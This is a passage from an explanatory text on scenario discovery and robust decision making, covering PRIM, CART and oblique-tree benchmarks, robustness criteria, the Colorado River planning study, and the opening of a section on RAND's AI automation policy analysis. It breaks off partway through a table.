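A simple box also makes it easier to discuss how likely failure is. In the first round of RAND's work with the Inland Empire water agency, scenario discovery produced a box with three limits that the analysts named "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling". They calculated that investing immediately in extra water efficiency might be worthwhile if this scenario had a probability above 25%. The best available estimate was 30%, too close to the threshold for any of the fixed plans to look robust, so the agency turned to adaptive ones. The analysts and managers could discuss the probability of failure because they had one named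 scenario to judge instead of 200 separate futures.

### Checking for chance findings

PRIM compares so many cuts that some will raise density by chance. It can also make a box restrict an input that has no effect on the outcome. Bryant and Lempert's procedure includes two checks for this.

The first is resampling, in which the analyst draws random subsets of the runs, repeats the search on each, and counts how often the same inputs receive limits. EMA Workbench did this ten times for the selected box. The supply of low-cost biomass, the backstop price and the elasticity of transportation demand received limits all ten times. The cost of producing biofuel received them nine times, biofuel yield and by-product electricity twice each, and the other three inputs never.

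The second check gives each limit a quasi-p-value, which estimates how easily chance could explain the limit's contribution to density. The calculation for production cost shows how this works. The selected box requires a production cost of at least $73, which excludes only the bottom 8% of the range. Without this limit, the box grows from 87 runs to 95 and from 67 failures to 68. The larger box has a density of 68/95, or 72%. If production cost made no difference, the 87 runs should fail at that rate too, which would give about 62 failures. The actual number is 67. The quasi-p-value is the probability of getting at least that many by chance:

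Quasi-p = P(X ≥ 67), where X follows a binomial distribution with 87 trials and probability 68/95

This comes to about 0.16, so luck could easily explain the limit. The quasi-p-values of the other three limits are all below 0.00001.

The two checks give different results for production cost, which passed nine of the ten resamples. One likely reason is that the subsets all come from the same 882 runs. If those runs contain an accidental pattern, most of the subsets will contain it too. New runs of the model would be a stricter test, and would take little computing time if the model is fast.

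They are called quasi-p-values because an ordinary p-value assumes that the researcher chose the hypothesis before seeing the data, whereas PRIM sets each limit to fit the data. As a result, they make limits look more reliable than they are. They also shrink as the number of runs grows, so with enough runs even a limit with a trivial effect will pass. The check is therefore better at removing weak limits than at proving that the rest are important. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), which also uses Bryant and Lempert's data, builds the check into the search by removing any candidate box that has a limit without a significant quasi-p-value.

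EMA Workbench drops the limit on production cost. The final box has three conditions:

- the supply of low-cost biomass is below about 756 million tons
- further biomass costs more than about $150 per ton
- the elasticity of transportation demand is between −0.42 and −0.20, so that people cut their fuel use only a little when prices rise

This box contains 68 of the 89 failures, a coverage of 76%. Inside it, 72% of runs fail (its density), compared with fewer than 3% outside. The combination makes economic sense because if people keep driving as fuel prices rise, meeting the 25% target takes more biofuel. Producers then use up the cheap biomass and have to pay the higher price for the rest. The box supports the biomass part of RAND's earlier conclusion and adds the behavior of drivers, which RAND's summary had left out. A government worried about cost could use the box to decide what to monitor,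 or write the requirement so that it loosens when biomass becomes scarce.

A policy can fail for more than one reason, so the last step is to remove the runs in the first box and search the rest for a second box. That left 787 runs, of which 21 were failures. The best second box had a density of only 35% (17 failures in 48 runs), far below the 80% minimum set for the search. The tutorial therefore leaves those 21 failures unexplained. An analyst who reported only the three conditions would imply that the requirement is safe everywhere else, although almost a quarter of the failures happened outside them.

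### Setting the failure threshold

PRIM's results depend on which runs the analyst has labeled as failures. To illustrate how much this can matter, the table gives the extra yearly cost of a renewable fuel requirement in eight invented futures.

| Price of further biomass | Drivers' response to prices | Cost of producing biofuel | Extra cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | High | 90 |
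| High | Weak | Low | 70 |
| High | Strong | High | 50 |
| High | Strong | Low | 40 |
| Low | Weak | High | 30 |
| Low | Weak | Low | 20 |
| Low | Strong | High | 15 |
| Low | Strong | Low | 10 |

If people are willing to pay up to $80 billion, the policy fails only in the first future, and a box needs all three conditions to describe it. With a limit of $60 billion, the first two futures fail. Both have a high biomass price and a weak response from drivers, so the box no longer needs a condition on production cost. With a limit of $35 billion, the first four futures fail, and the box needs only the condition on biomass price. All three boxes have 100% coverage and density, so neither measure helps choose the right threshold.

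The threshold also changes which remedies appear to work. With a limit of $80 billion, the government can prevent failure by making biomass cheaper, making production cheaper or helping drivers use less fuel. At $60 billion, cheaper production is no longer enough. At $35 billion, only cheaper biomass is enough. Two officials who fully trust the same model could recommend different programs because they disagree about how much the public should pay for cleaner fuel. The model calculates the cost, but the acceptable limit depends on how people weigh lower emissions against other uses of the money, and on who pays.

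Some thresholds hide this judgment. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide to energy modeling software, describes how users can select the runs whose costs are in the top quarter or set a custom limit, such as 20% above the baseline. The first option is convenient, but it labels a quarter of the runs as high-cost even if all of them are affordable, or if none are. It can show what separates expensive futures from cheaper ones, but not whether a policy is acceptable. A fixed limit can show that, because any number of runs, from none to all, may exceed it.

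Analysts can also define failure by regret instead of a fixed limit. Lempert describes a study for Israel's government, whose ministers disagreed about priorities for the country's natural gas supply. The analysts compared four strategies by their cost relative to one another. Most of the variation in relative cost came from one ratio, the cost of imported liquefied gas divided by the cost of gas from Israel's deep-water fields. This finding helped the ministers choose among the strategies.

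The Inland Empire study suggests that real results depend on the definition of failure. In the first round, the agency and its constituents counted a future as a failure if it brought water shortages, and one of the three conditions was a recycling program that fell short of its goals. When the analysts later defined failure by cost, a strong effect of climate on imported water replaced the recycling condition, and the other two stayed. The rounds differed in other ways too, so the new definition may not account for the whole change. Still, a manager who had seen only the first result might have focused on recycling and given too little attention to imports.

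Anyone who studies delegation to AI also has to choose a threshold for failure. Suppose a model calculates the share of delegated decisions that people could take back within a month. One person might accept 50%, while another might insist on 95% for hospitals and power grids, and the search could find different causes of failure at each threshold. Analysts can show the effect of such disagreements by repeating the search with several thresholds. Ter Horst and colleagues include repeating the whole process for different outcomes as an optional step. If an input keeps its limit at every threshold the parties consider reasonable, they can agree that it matters without agreeing on what counts as failure. The case for acting on an input that appears at only one threshold depends on accepting that threshold, which is a value judgment.

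## How well the algorithms recover a region that is already known

A box with good coverage and density can still have the wrong shape. For example, nobody knows the true outline of the region where the renewable energy requirement becomes too expensive, so PRIM's box can't be checked against it. Researchers therefore replace the simulation with a shape they draw themselves. They scatter points over the input space, label the points inside the shape as failures, and give an algorithm only the points and the labels. Then they compare the region it returns with the shape.

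### Shapes, blurred edges and irrelevant inputs

The benchmark that ter Horst and colleagues published in 2026 has eight shapes, five in two dimensions and three in three. All of them are hard for PRIM because they have edges that don't run parallel to the axes, while a PRIM box has only edges that do. The simplest is a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees. A star has straight edges at many angles, so no single rotation aligns them all with the axes. The other six shapes also have curved edges. They are a sine wave, a saddle, and two- and three-dimensional versions of a barbell and a radial segment.

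In real models, the boundary between success and failure is rarely sharp. A model with random elements can fail in one run and succeed in the next with the same inputs, and near a tipping point a tiny change in an input can reverse the result. The benchmark imitates this by relabeling some points outside the shape as failures. The chance of relabeling falls exponentially with distance from the shape's edge, and a parameter λ sets the width of the zone where successes and failures mix. Even an algorithm that recovered the shape exactly would therefore miss some of the points labeled as failures.

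The researchers can also add inputs that are random noise, up to a total of 30. Policy models often have many inputs of which only a few matter, and a good algorithm should leave the rest out of its rules. They score the algorithms on coverage, density, running time and interpretability, which they measure by the number of regions in the answer and the number of inputs each rule combines.

### How the competing algorithms divide the space

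PRIM shrinks a single box by thin slices. CART (Classification and Regression Trees) instead splits all the runs in two at some value of one input, then splits each part again, and so on. At each step it chooses the split that leaves the two parts purest. A common measure of impurity, for a group in which a share p of the runs fail, is

Impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail, which gives an impurity of 0.32. One possible split puts 40 runs with 18 failures on one side and 60 runs with two failures on the other, which lowers the size-weighted average impurity to 0.24. CART makes this split if no other split gives a lower average. It keeps splitting the parts until they are small or pure enough, then labels each one as failing or not. The parts labeled as failing together make up the scenario.

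*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) introduced PCA-PRIM, which handles slanted regions by rotating the axes before running PRIM. It chooses the rotation by applying principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which a set of points is most spread out, to the failing runs. The resulting box is tilted in the original input space. The drawback is that each limit now applies to a weighted sum of inputs, such as biomass supply plus half the oil price, instead of a single input. The same rotation also applies everywhere, even if the region slants differently in different places.

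An oblique decision tree works like CART but can cut at an angle, and it can choose a new angle for every cut. Each rule has the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≤ v

where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights and v is a threshold. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2025), ter Horst screened six such algorithms and picked one called HHCART(D) to compare with the established methods. At each split, it finds the direction of greatest spread among the failing runs, and does the same for the other runs. It reflects the data so that this direction lines up with an axis, looks for the best ordinary cut there, and converts that cut back into a slanted one. If an ordinary cut on the original inputs would reduce impurity more, it uses that instead.

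### What the benchmark found

The published comparison covers the rotated rectangle and the two-dimensional barbell, each with 10,000 points and moderately blurred edges (λ = 0.05). The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of coverage and density, calculated here from the reported figures:

F1 = 2 × coverage × density / (coverage + density)

| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | F1 | Regions |
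|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 79% | 1 |
| Rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 77% | 3 |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 79% | 2 |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 83% | 4 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 83% | 1 |

Geometry alone could explain much of PRIM's shortfall on the rectangle. Suppose the region is a square turned by 45 degrees, with sharp edges and unlimited data. An upright square box of the same size and center misses the region's four corners and includes four empty corners of its own, so coverage and density are both about 83%. The largest upright box that fits entirely inside the region has a density of 100% but a coverage of only 50%. More runs would not improve these figures, and the tradeoff would be worse for a long thin strip at the same angle.

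HHCART(D) did not find the four slanted lines that describe the rectangle exactly and would have avoided this problem. Ter Horst and colleagues give two reasons. The algorithm takes whichever cut helps most at that moment, without accounting for how several cuts will combine. It also tries only the few directions it derives from the spread of the points, so it cannot find an edge that runs in another direction. Many of its cuts were almost parallel to the axes. On the barbell, it drew one large region around the whole shape and included much of the mixed zone beside the connecting bar. Letting the tree grow two levels deeper brought coverage and density to 83% each, but with three regions and seven slanted inequalities.

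HHCART(D) scored slightly better, and on the rectangle it beat the selected PRIM box on both coverage and density. The conclusion that it does not outperform the older methods therefore depends on how much a user values simple rules. Valuing them is reasonable in policy work, where a committee can discuss a limit on fuel prices more easily than a limit on a weighted sum of fuel prices, growth and investment risk. Ter Horst's thesis adds a more damaging result from a model of the European Union's energy transition, where the algorithm produced long rules that combined many inputs but were, on inspection, effectively one-input rules.

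The test covered only two shapes, however. Ter Horst and colleagues designed the workflow to drop an algorithm that shows no clear advantage on simple shapes, so they did not compare HHCART(D) with PRIM and CART on 30 inputs. The result is stronger evidence against HHCART(D) than against slanted rules in general. The researchers suggest that a tree whose cuts were chosen together, with only a few inputs in each, might do better.

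### Earlier comparisons

In 2008 Robert Lempert, Benjamin Bryant and Steven Bankes had already warned that CART may produce more boxes, after testing it and PRIM on four shapes built from tapered, intersecting barrels, in 3 and 10 dimensions. In *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) conclude from the literature that CART often has better coverage and density than PRIM but can need too many regions to be useful. In the 2026 benchmark, CART needed more regions than PRIM on both shapes but beat it on only one measure for each. On the barbell its coverage was higher and its density slightly lower, and on the rectangle the reverse was true.

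Rotation has performed better than the oblique tree. Dalal and colleagues compared PRIM with PCA-PRIM on ten artificial datasets, eight with 5 inputs and two with 15. According to ter Horst, PCA-PRIM raised the F1 score by 37% on the artificial data and by 16% on a policy model. The researchers chose artificial datasets with slanted regions, where rotation helps most. The 16% gain is therefore probably a better guide to practice, although it comes from one model. PCA-PRIM did poorly on pentagons, rings, circles and some concave shapes.

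These datasets also show why a shared benchmark is useful. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, tried to rebuild them from the published descriptions. Three of the rebuilt datasets looked different from the original plots, and one contained no failures.

### When there are too few runs

With 10,000 points and two inputs, an algorithm has plenty of data. Bryant and Lempert had 882 runs for nine inputs, and a slow model may allow far fewer. Scarcity misleads PRIM because it judges each slice by the runs that happen to fall in it. If a share μ of the possible futures in a slice fail, and the slice contains n randomly drawn runs, the observed share varies from sample to sample:

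Variance = μ × (1 − μ) / n

With 400 runs and slices of 5%, the first slice contains 20 runs. If μ is 8%, the standard error of the slice's failure rate is about 6 percentage points, and there is a 19% chance that the slice contains no failures. PRIM may then cut off the slice even if the input has no effect. After 20 cuts, a slice contains only about seven runs.

Arzamasov gives an example with five inputs, where a run fails only if the first input is above 0.6 and the second is above 0.8. A few runs are randomly mislabeled. Of 100 runs, nine were true failures. Nine points cannot fill the ranges of the three irrelevant inputs, so they left empty strips along the edges, which PRIM cut away. One mislabeled run outside the true region also delayed useful cuts. The search stopped with 20 runs in the box, so at least 11 of them were not true failures.

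Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *REDS*, reduce such errors by putting a statistical model between the simulation and PRIM. They train a model, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the existing runs to predict whether a future will fail. They then draw 100,000 new points from the same ranges, label them with the trained model, and run PRIM on them. This works better than running PRIM on the original runs if the trained model's squared error in estimating a slice's failure rate is smaller than the variance above. In the five-input example with 400 runs, the error for one slice fell from 0.0035 to 0.0002.

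The early version of this work reported that the new method needed 75% fewer simulation runs on average, because 400 runs gave results comparable to 1,600 with ordinary PRIM. The later version compared the method with a stronger baseline, PRIM with a slice size tuned to each dataset, and revised the saving to between 50% and 75%, depending on the measure. The table gives averages over 33 test problems, each repeated 50 times. Consistency is the volume that boxes from two samples share, divided by the volume they cover together.

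| | PRIM, 400 runs | Tuned PRIM, 400 runs | Tuned PRIM, 800 runs | New method, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the last box | 81% | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| Consistency | 43% | 47% | 49% | 54% |
| Inputs with limits | 7.8 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Irrelevant inputs with limits | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Tuning alone removed most of the limits on irrelevant inputs, and it needs no second model. PRIM climbs step by step and can get stuck on a local peak, so Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, had proposed repeating the search on random subsets of the runs and inputs. In Arzamasov and Böhm's tests with 400 runs, repeating the search 50 times raised density only from 81% to 82%.

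The new method's gain depends most on how accurately the trained model imitates the simulation. The version in the table used boosted trees. With a support vector machine instead, the overall balance of coverage and density was slightly worse than with tuned PRIM. The gain was larger for problems with more inputs (a rank correlation of 0.74) and shrank as the number of runs grew. Arzamasov and Böhm suspect that the complexity of the region's edge also matters, but have not measured it. The method itself takes computing time, and they estimate that with 400 runs it saves time only if one simulation takes longer than about two seconds.

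They also tried it on the renewable energy data, where the density of the last box rose from 84% with tuned PRIM to 94%, and consistency rose from 41% to 61%. The 41% consistency is a reason for caution about the most tightly drawn boxes, because the boxes shared less than half of their combined volume even though the samples shared most of their runs.

However, the 100,000 labels are predictions from a model trained on the original runs. If none of those runs landed in a small pocket of failures, the model will probably miss it too. Torres Lahoz and colleagues favor adaptive sampling, which spends new simulation runs near the edges of a box that PRIM has already found. The new runs add real information where the edge is uncertain, but they can still miss a pocket far from any box.

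### What a user can infer from a box

A box describes how the model behaves within the ranges that the analyst sampled. Arzamasov and Böhm use a one-input problem to show how much those ranges can matter. Suppose every run fails when the input is below 1, half fail between 1 and 2, and none fail above 2. One alternative to PRIM returns the single box that scores best on a formula combining size and density. It returns the box from 0 to 1 if the input's range ends below 3 and the box from 0 to 2 if the range ends above 3, although the model has not changed. PRIM produces a series of boxes, which can include both.

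The straight sides of a box are weak evidence of the region's true shape. On the barbell, PRIM found the two round ends and left out the bar between them, so a user could mistake one connected region for two unrelated ways to fail. A slanted edge is likely wherever failure depends on the balance between two inputs, as it might between the rates at which people lose and relearn skills in a model of AI delegation. An analyst who suspects such a balance can calculate the ratio or difference and give it to PRIM as an extra input. In the Israeli gas study, for example, a limit on the ratio of two fuel costs would be a slanted line on a chart of those costs. The rule stays readable because the analyst chooses a meaningful combination.

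Boxes are least reliable near their edges, particularly where failures and successes mix. The box in the renewable energy study has a density of 72%, but that is an average, and the failure rate may be much lower near an edge than deep inside. Its limit of 756 million tons of cheap biomass is therefore not a sharp line between a dangerous 750 million and a safe 760 million. A planner who expects a supply close to the limit would learn more from extra runs around that value than from checking which side of the limit it falls on.

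## Choosing a policy across many futures: robustness criteria and the Colorado River study

After a few rounds of finding where a policy fails and revising it, analysts usually have several candidates, each of which does poorly in different futures. To choose among them, analysts have to reduce each policy's results across all the futures to a single score. The rules for doing this are called robustness criteria. Decision theorists have proposed many of these criteria, which don't always rank the same policy first.

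### Five criteria and three policies

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compare the best-known criteria, most of which date from the middle of the 20th century:

- Wald's criterion picks the policy with the best worst result.
- Savage's criterion picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- Hurwicz's criterion gives each policy a score of α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result). The decision maker chooses α, between 0 and 1, to express how optimistic to be.
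- Laplace's criterion gives every future equal weight and picks the highest average.
- Starr's domain criterion picks the policy that meets a minimum standard in the largest share of futures. This is a form of satisficing, which means looking for a result that is good enough instead of the best possible one.

Three invented policies in four futures are enough to make the criteria conflict. Higher scores are better.

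| Policy | Scores in the four futures | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 8, 8, 7, 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 3 |

A ranks first under Laplace's criterion, B under Wald's and C under Savage's. Under Hurwicz's criterion, A scores 10α, B scores 6 and C scores 3 + 5α, so all three tie at 6 when α is 0.6. A more cautious person would choose B, and a more optimistic one would choose A. C never wins outright, because the criterion uses only a policy's best and worst results.

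The policy favored by Starr's criterion depends on the minimum standard. If the minimum is 5, B meets it in all four futures and the others each meet it in three. If the minimum is 7, B never meets it, while A and C each still meet it in three futures. Counting the futures in which each policy performs best would favor A, which does so in three of the four.

The choice of futures also affects each criterion differently. Suppose the fourth future is a severe drought, and the analyst adds two more droughts that produce the same scores. The average falls to 5 for A and 5.3 for C but stays at 6 for B, so B now ranks first under Laplace, although the policies haven't changed. The added droughts don't change the results under Wald or Savage, but a single extreme future can decide the result under either of those criteria, even if few people find it believable.

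McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the criterion to the decision. A city that must not run out of water has a natural minimum standard, so Starr's criterion suits it. If officials worry more about paying for plants that sit idle, they can measure regret in money. The worse the consequences of failure, the more reason they have to choose a criterion based mainly on bad futures.

### How often the criteria disagree

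To see how much the choice of criterion matters, McPhail and colleagues applied ten criteria to three existing studies. One tested 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures. Another tested 19 ways of operating the dam on Lake Como in Italy in 28 futures. The last tested 11 flood protection plans in 3,000 futures for the Waas, an imaginary river that resembles part of the Rhine delta. For every two criteria, the researchers counted the pairs of policies that the two criteria ranked in the same order.

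| Criteria | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Savage | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Laplace and Hurwicz | 90% | 95% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Wald and Savage | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Wald and Laplace | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

The classic criteria mostly agree, except for Wald's in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, meaning that supply didn't meet demand in any year, so Wald's criterion ranked them as equal. The other criteria could still distinguish between them. Agreement was much lower for criteria that measure the shape of the results instead of their level. A criterion based on the spread of a policy's results agreed with Laplace's on only 9% to 47% of pairs.

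Two criteria can agree on most pairs of plans and still rank different plans first. The 72 Adelaide plans form 2,556 pairs, so two criteria that agree on 95% of them still disagree on about 128, which could include pairs of top-ranked plans. The comparison also leaves out Starr's criterion, so it doesn't show how much the choice of a minimum standard matters.

The Lake Como policies and futures came from a 2016 study by Giuliani and Castelletti, which compared the criteria of Wald, Savage, Hurwicz and Laplace, along with one based only on each policy's best result. According to McPhail and colleagues, the study found that people whose criterion doesn't fit their attitude to risk can underestimate how well the system will perform. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt reached a related conclusion in *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016), using a model of Europe's energy transition. They advise using several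 criteria and reporting a policy's average result separately from the spread around it, so that decision makers can see the trade-off between the two.

When one policy does better than another in every future, none of the five criteria can rank it lower. The criteria conflict seriously when policies fail in different futures. Scenario discovery is most useful in these cases because its boxes show which futures cause the disagreement, so people can debate those futures rather than the formulas.

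### The Colorado River in 23,508 futures

A large planning study of the Colorado River used a version of Starr's criterion to choose among policies. The river supplies seven American states and Mexico, and the states' legal claims exceed its average flow over the past century. Reservoirs, chiefly Lake Powell and Lake Mead downstream of it, have covered the gap. In 2010 the federal government and the seven states began the study to examine how to balance supply and demand through 2060. RAND carried out much of the technical analysis. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*, by Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, describes this work, as does *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study Technical Report G* (2012), by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the system.

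The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of streamflow with six paths for water demand and two sets of rules for operating the big reservoirs after 2026, which gives 23,508 futures. The streamflow sequences came from four sources:

| Source of streamflow | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Records from about the past 100 years | 103 |
| Reconstructions covering nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 |
| A blend of the two | 500 |
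| Climate model projections | 112 |

Counting every future once would have given the reconstructions 64% of the weight and the climate projections 6%, because researchers had more reconstructions than projections. The analysts therefore resampled the runs so that each source counted equally. Other weightings changed the failure regions only modestly. The Bureau of Reclamation warns against reading the resulting percentages as probabilities.

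A monthly simulation of 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users produced the results. The study tracked 30 measures of performance, covering water deliveries, electricity, salinity, floods, recreation and wildlife. Each had its own failure threshold, which specialists and the states helped to set. For deliveries, the main ones were:

- a Lee Ferry deficit, when less than 75 million acre-feet passes the dividing point between the Upper and Lower Basins in ten years (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic meters)
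- Lake Mead below 1,000 feet above sea level, the lowest level at which the Las Vegas area's water authority could then pump from its lower intake
- a Lower Basin shortage of more than 1 million acre-feet over two years, or more than 1.5 million over five

### Where the existing system fails

With no new measures, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet at least once in 13% of futures between 2012 and 2026, and in 40% between 2041 and 2060. Some of these failures occurred even when streamflow followed the historical record, so climate change was not the only cause.

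Scenario discovery worked a little differently here than in the renewable energy study, because a streamflow sequence is a series of yearly values and not a single number. The analysts calculated summaries of each sequence, such as its average, its trend and its driest five, eight and ten years, and looked for the ones that best separated failure from success. Two summaries did most of the work. A Lee Ferry deficit occurred in 19% of all futures, and the box that describes these failures has two limits:

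- average flow from 2012 to 2060 below 13.8 million acre-feet a year
- average flow in the driest eight years below 11.2 million acre-feet a year

The box has 85% coverage and 87% density without any limit on demand or on the operating rules. Lake Mead was more fragile, falling below 1,000 feet in 47% of futures. This typically happened when average flow was below 15 million acre-feet, only slightly less than the historical average, and there was an eight-year drought with average flow below 13 million.

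### Portfolios that respond to signposts

The study team then asked the public for remedies and received about 160 submissions. The analysts merged similar ideas, rated them on 17 criteria such as cost, legal risk and energy use, and simulated each one to learn which kinds of failure it could reduce. Conservation helped with every kind of delivery failure. Ocean desalination helped the Lower Basin but did not reduce shortages upstream.

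The Colorado River study grouped the options for supplying or saving water into four portfolios. Portfolio A included the widest range, with 36 options that could together supply or save about 6.3 million acre-feet a year. Portfolio B favored technically proven, reliable options, and Portfolio C favored options that use little energy and leave more water in the rivers. Portfolio D contained only the options in both B and C.

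The simplest policy was to carry out all of Portfolio A as early as possible. In a test on a subset of the futures, this almost eliminated Lee Ferry deficits and cut the share of years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet from 22% to 2%. But it would cost nearly $8 billion a year, and in wet futures much of the money would buy water that nobody needed.

The analysts therefore made the portfolios adaptive. They searched the runs for conditions that tend to come before each kind of failure and used them as signposts. For low water in Lake Mead, the signpost combined a lake level of 1,040 feet with a five-year average flow of 13.35 million acre-feet, and it gave about three years' warning. When a signpost appeared, the model added up to four suitable options a year from those available. Each option then stayed in place for the rest of the run.

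The table compares the existing system with the adaptive version of Portfolio A between 2041 and 2060.

| Failure | Futures with a failure, no new measures | Futures with a failure, Portfolio A | Years with a failure, no new measures | Years with a failure, Portfolio A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Ferry deficit | 16% | 4–5% | 6% | 1% |
| Lower Basin shortage, two-year measure | 80% | 35% | 51% | 10% |
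| Lower Basin shortage, five-year measure | 87% | 61% | 59% | 23% |

The last row shows that Portfolio A's performance depends on how success is defined. If success means no serious shortage at all, the portfolio still fails in 61% of futures. It looks better to someone who can tolerate an occasional bad year, because it removes more than half of the bad years. Both judgments use a minimum standard, but the first applies it to whole futures and the second to single years.

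The analysts also repeated scenario discovery with Portfolio A in place. The limits for a Lee Ferry deficit fell from 13.8 to 13.2 million acre-feet for average flow, and from 11.2 to 10 million for the eight-year drought. Water managers can use this measure of the portfolio's benefit because it shows how much drier the river could become before deliveries failed.

None of the portfolios was best on every measure. Portfolios A and C included a water bank, which stores conserved water to protect the Upper Basin's deliveries. With them, Lee Ferry deficits occurred in 4–5% of futures, compared with 9–11% for B and D. A and B included more desalination and did the most for Lake Mead. All four slightly raised the risk of floods, because fuller reservoirs have less room for sudden inflows. The simulation exaggerated the benefits for the Upper Basin, because it moved demand from small tributaries,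 where many of the shortages occur, onto the larger rivers. A robustness criterion can't resolve these trade-offs between places and purposes, because it compares futures on one measure at a time.

### First steps and later steps

The adaptive runs also helped the analysts decide what to do first. For each option, they recorded the share of futures in which the signposts triggered it, and how long after becoming available it was triggered. An option needed in most futures as soon as it is available is a good first step. If an option is needed in most futures but only much later, it makes sense to start planning and postpone the heavy spending. An option needed in few futures can wait as a contingency.

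Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination consistently improved the system. Ocean desalination, watershed management and groundwater banking could be added in futures that need more investment. According to Water Politics' summary of RAND's work, conservation should start soon in any case.

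The choice of first steps depends partly on the model's rules. Conservation was among the few options available before 2021, so a signpost that appeared in 2017 could trigger little else. Conservation therefore ranks high partly because it can start quickly, an advantage separate from low cost or effectiveness.

### Searching for policies with an algorithm

The Colorado study tested portfolios that people had put together. Many-objective robust decision making (MORDM), which RAND lists among the methods related to RDM, first uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for candidate policies. The algorithm is similar to the genetic one in the carbon tax study, but it scores each policy separately on several objectives, such as cost, reliability and flood risk. It discards a policy only if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. The remaining policies then go through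 the usual steps of RDM.

The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance how much flood risk a cheaper water supply is worth. The main danger is that a search based on one future can discard policies before anyone tests them in others. If the algorithm had used only the first of the four invented futures above, A would have scored 10, C 8 and B 6. It would have kept only A, which scores zero in the fourth future. The 19 Lake Como policies came from such a search, which used the historical climate. The Waas study instead searched for policies that were robust across many futures. This reduces the danger but takes many more runs, and the analysts have to choose a robustness criterion before seeing any results.

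### When an adaptive policy fails

An adaptive policy works only if the time between the signpost and the failure is longer than the time needed to agree on a response and carry it out. The table shows how long some of the Colorado options take, assuming work started in 2013.

| Option | First year available | Years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Farm and city conservation | 2016 | 3 |
| Groundwater desalination | 2021 | 8 |
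| Desalination on Mexico's Pacific coast | 2026 | 13 |
| Desalination on California's coast | 2031 | 18 |
| Importing water from the Missouri River | 2041 | 28 |

The signposts for Lake Mead and for Lower Basin shortages gave three years' warning, and the one for Lee Ferry gave five. If planning began only when a signpost appeared, only the options that take three to five years to prepare could be ready in time. The study instead assumed that preparation for every option began in 2013, so that each was ready when its date came. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges that this is unrealistic. The results are therefore closer to the best that an adaptive plan could achieve than to what a real one would. Even with this assumption, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet in 15% to 17% of futures between 2027 and 2040, because some of the new desalination that would have raised it was not available until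 after 2040.

Setting a signpost to appear earlier produces more false alarms, so the study used the longest warning that still predicted failure reasonably well. Flows in the Upper Basin vary so much from year to year that no such warning existed for shortages there, and the first shortage served as the signpost. Doing slow, cheap work early, such as permits and designs, is often better than using a more sensitive signpost, because it shortens the response time without committing anyone to the full cost.

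People may also see the signpost and still not act. Flow at Lee Ferry averaged about 12.6 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2017, according to the *Colorado River Risk Study*, below the 13.35 million in the Lake Mead signpost. Berggren, of the advocacy group Western Resource Advocates, describes two decades of emergency measures and short-term agreements while both large reservoirs fell to historic lows. Carly Jerla, who heads the federal agency's long-term planning, said in remarks published by Coyote Gulch (2025) that its policies "weren't robust enough." The agency has since stopped planning around a best guess of the river's flow and now looks for operating rules that work under many conditions. But the seven states also have to agree, and *As Colorado River Negotiations Near a Critical Deadline* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that they were still trying to after four years of talks. The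 2012 simulation had no such delay, since its options took effect as soon as a signpost triggered them.

Sometimes a step is no longer possible by the time people want to take it. A water bank has to fill before a drought, because there is little water to spare once the shortage begins. A policy of delegating everything to AI until tests show that human skills are slipping could fail in the same way, because the people who could retrain the others may already have left. Steps like these have to begin before any signpost appears, by storing water in wetter years or keeping some staff in practice, even though the expense will prove unnecessary in many futures.

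## RAND's analysis of AI automation policy

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) used robust decision making to look for policies that keep incomes growing while limiting the growth of inequality. Governments deciding whether to encourage or restrain AI have no record comparable to the century of flow data that Colorado River planners had, and competition between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before governments have worked out a coherent policy.

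### Horizontal and vertical automation

The study uses an economic growth model that separates two kinds of automation. In horizontal automation, machines take over tasks from people. In vertical automation, machines get better at tasks they already do. For example, a bank automates horizontally when software replaces the staff who interview loan applicants, and vertically when it replaces its existing application-screening software with a more accurate version.

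The two can have opposite effects on wages. An invented economy with two tasks, much simpler than Sytsma's model, illustrates this. Machines supply M units of one task and people supply H units of the other. The tasks are complements, which means that more of one is worth little without more of the other:

Output = 2 × M × H / (M + H)

Both M and H start at 1, and workers earn what one more unit of their labor would add to output.

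| | Total output | Workers' income | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
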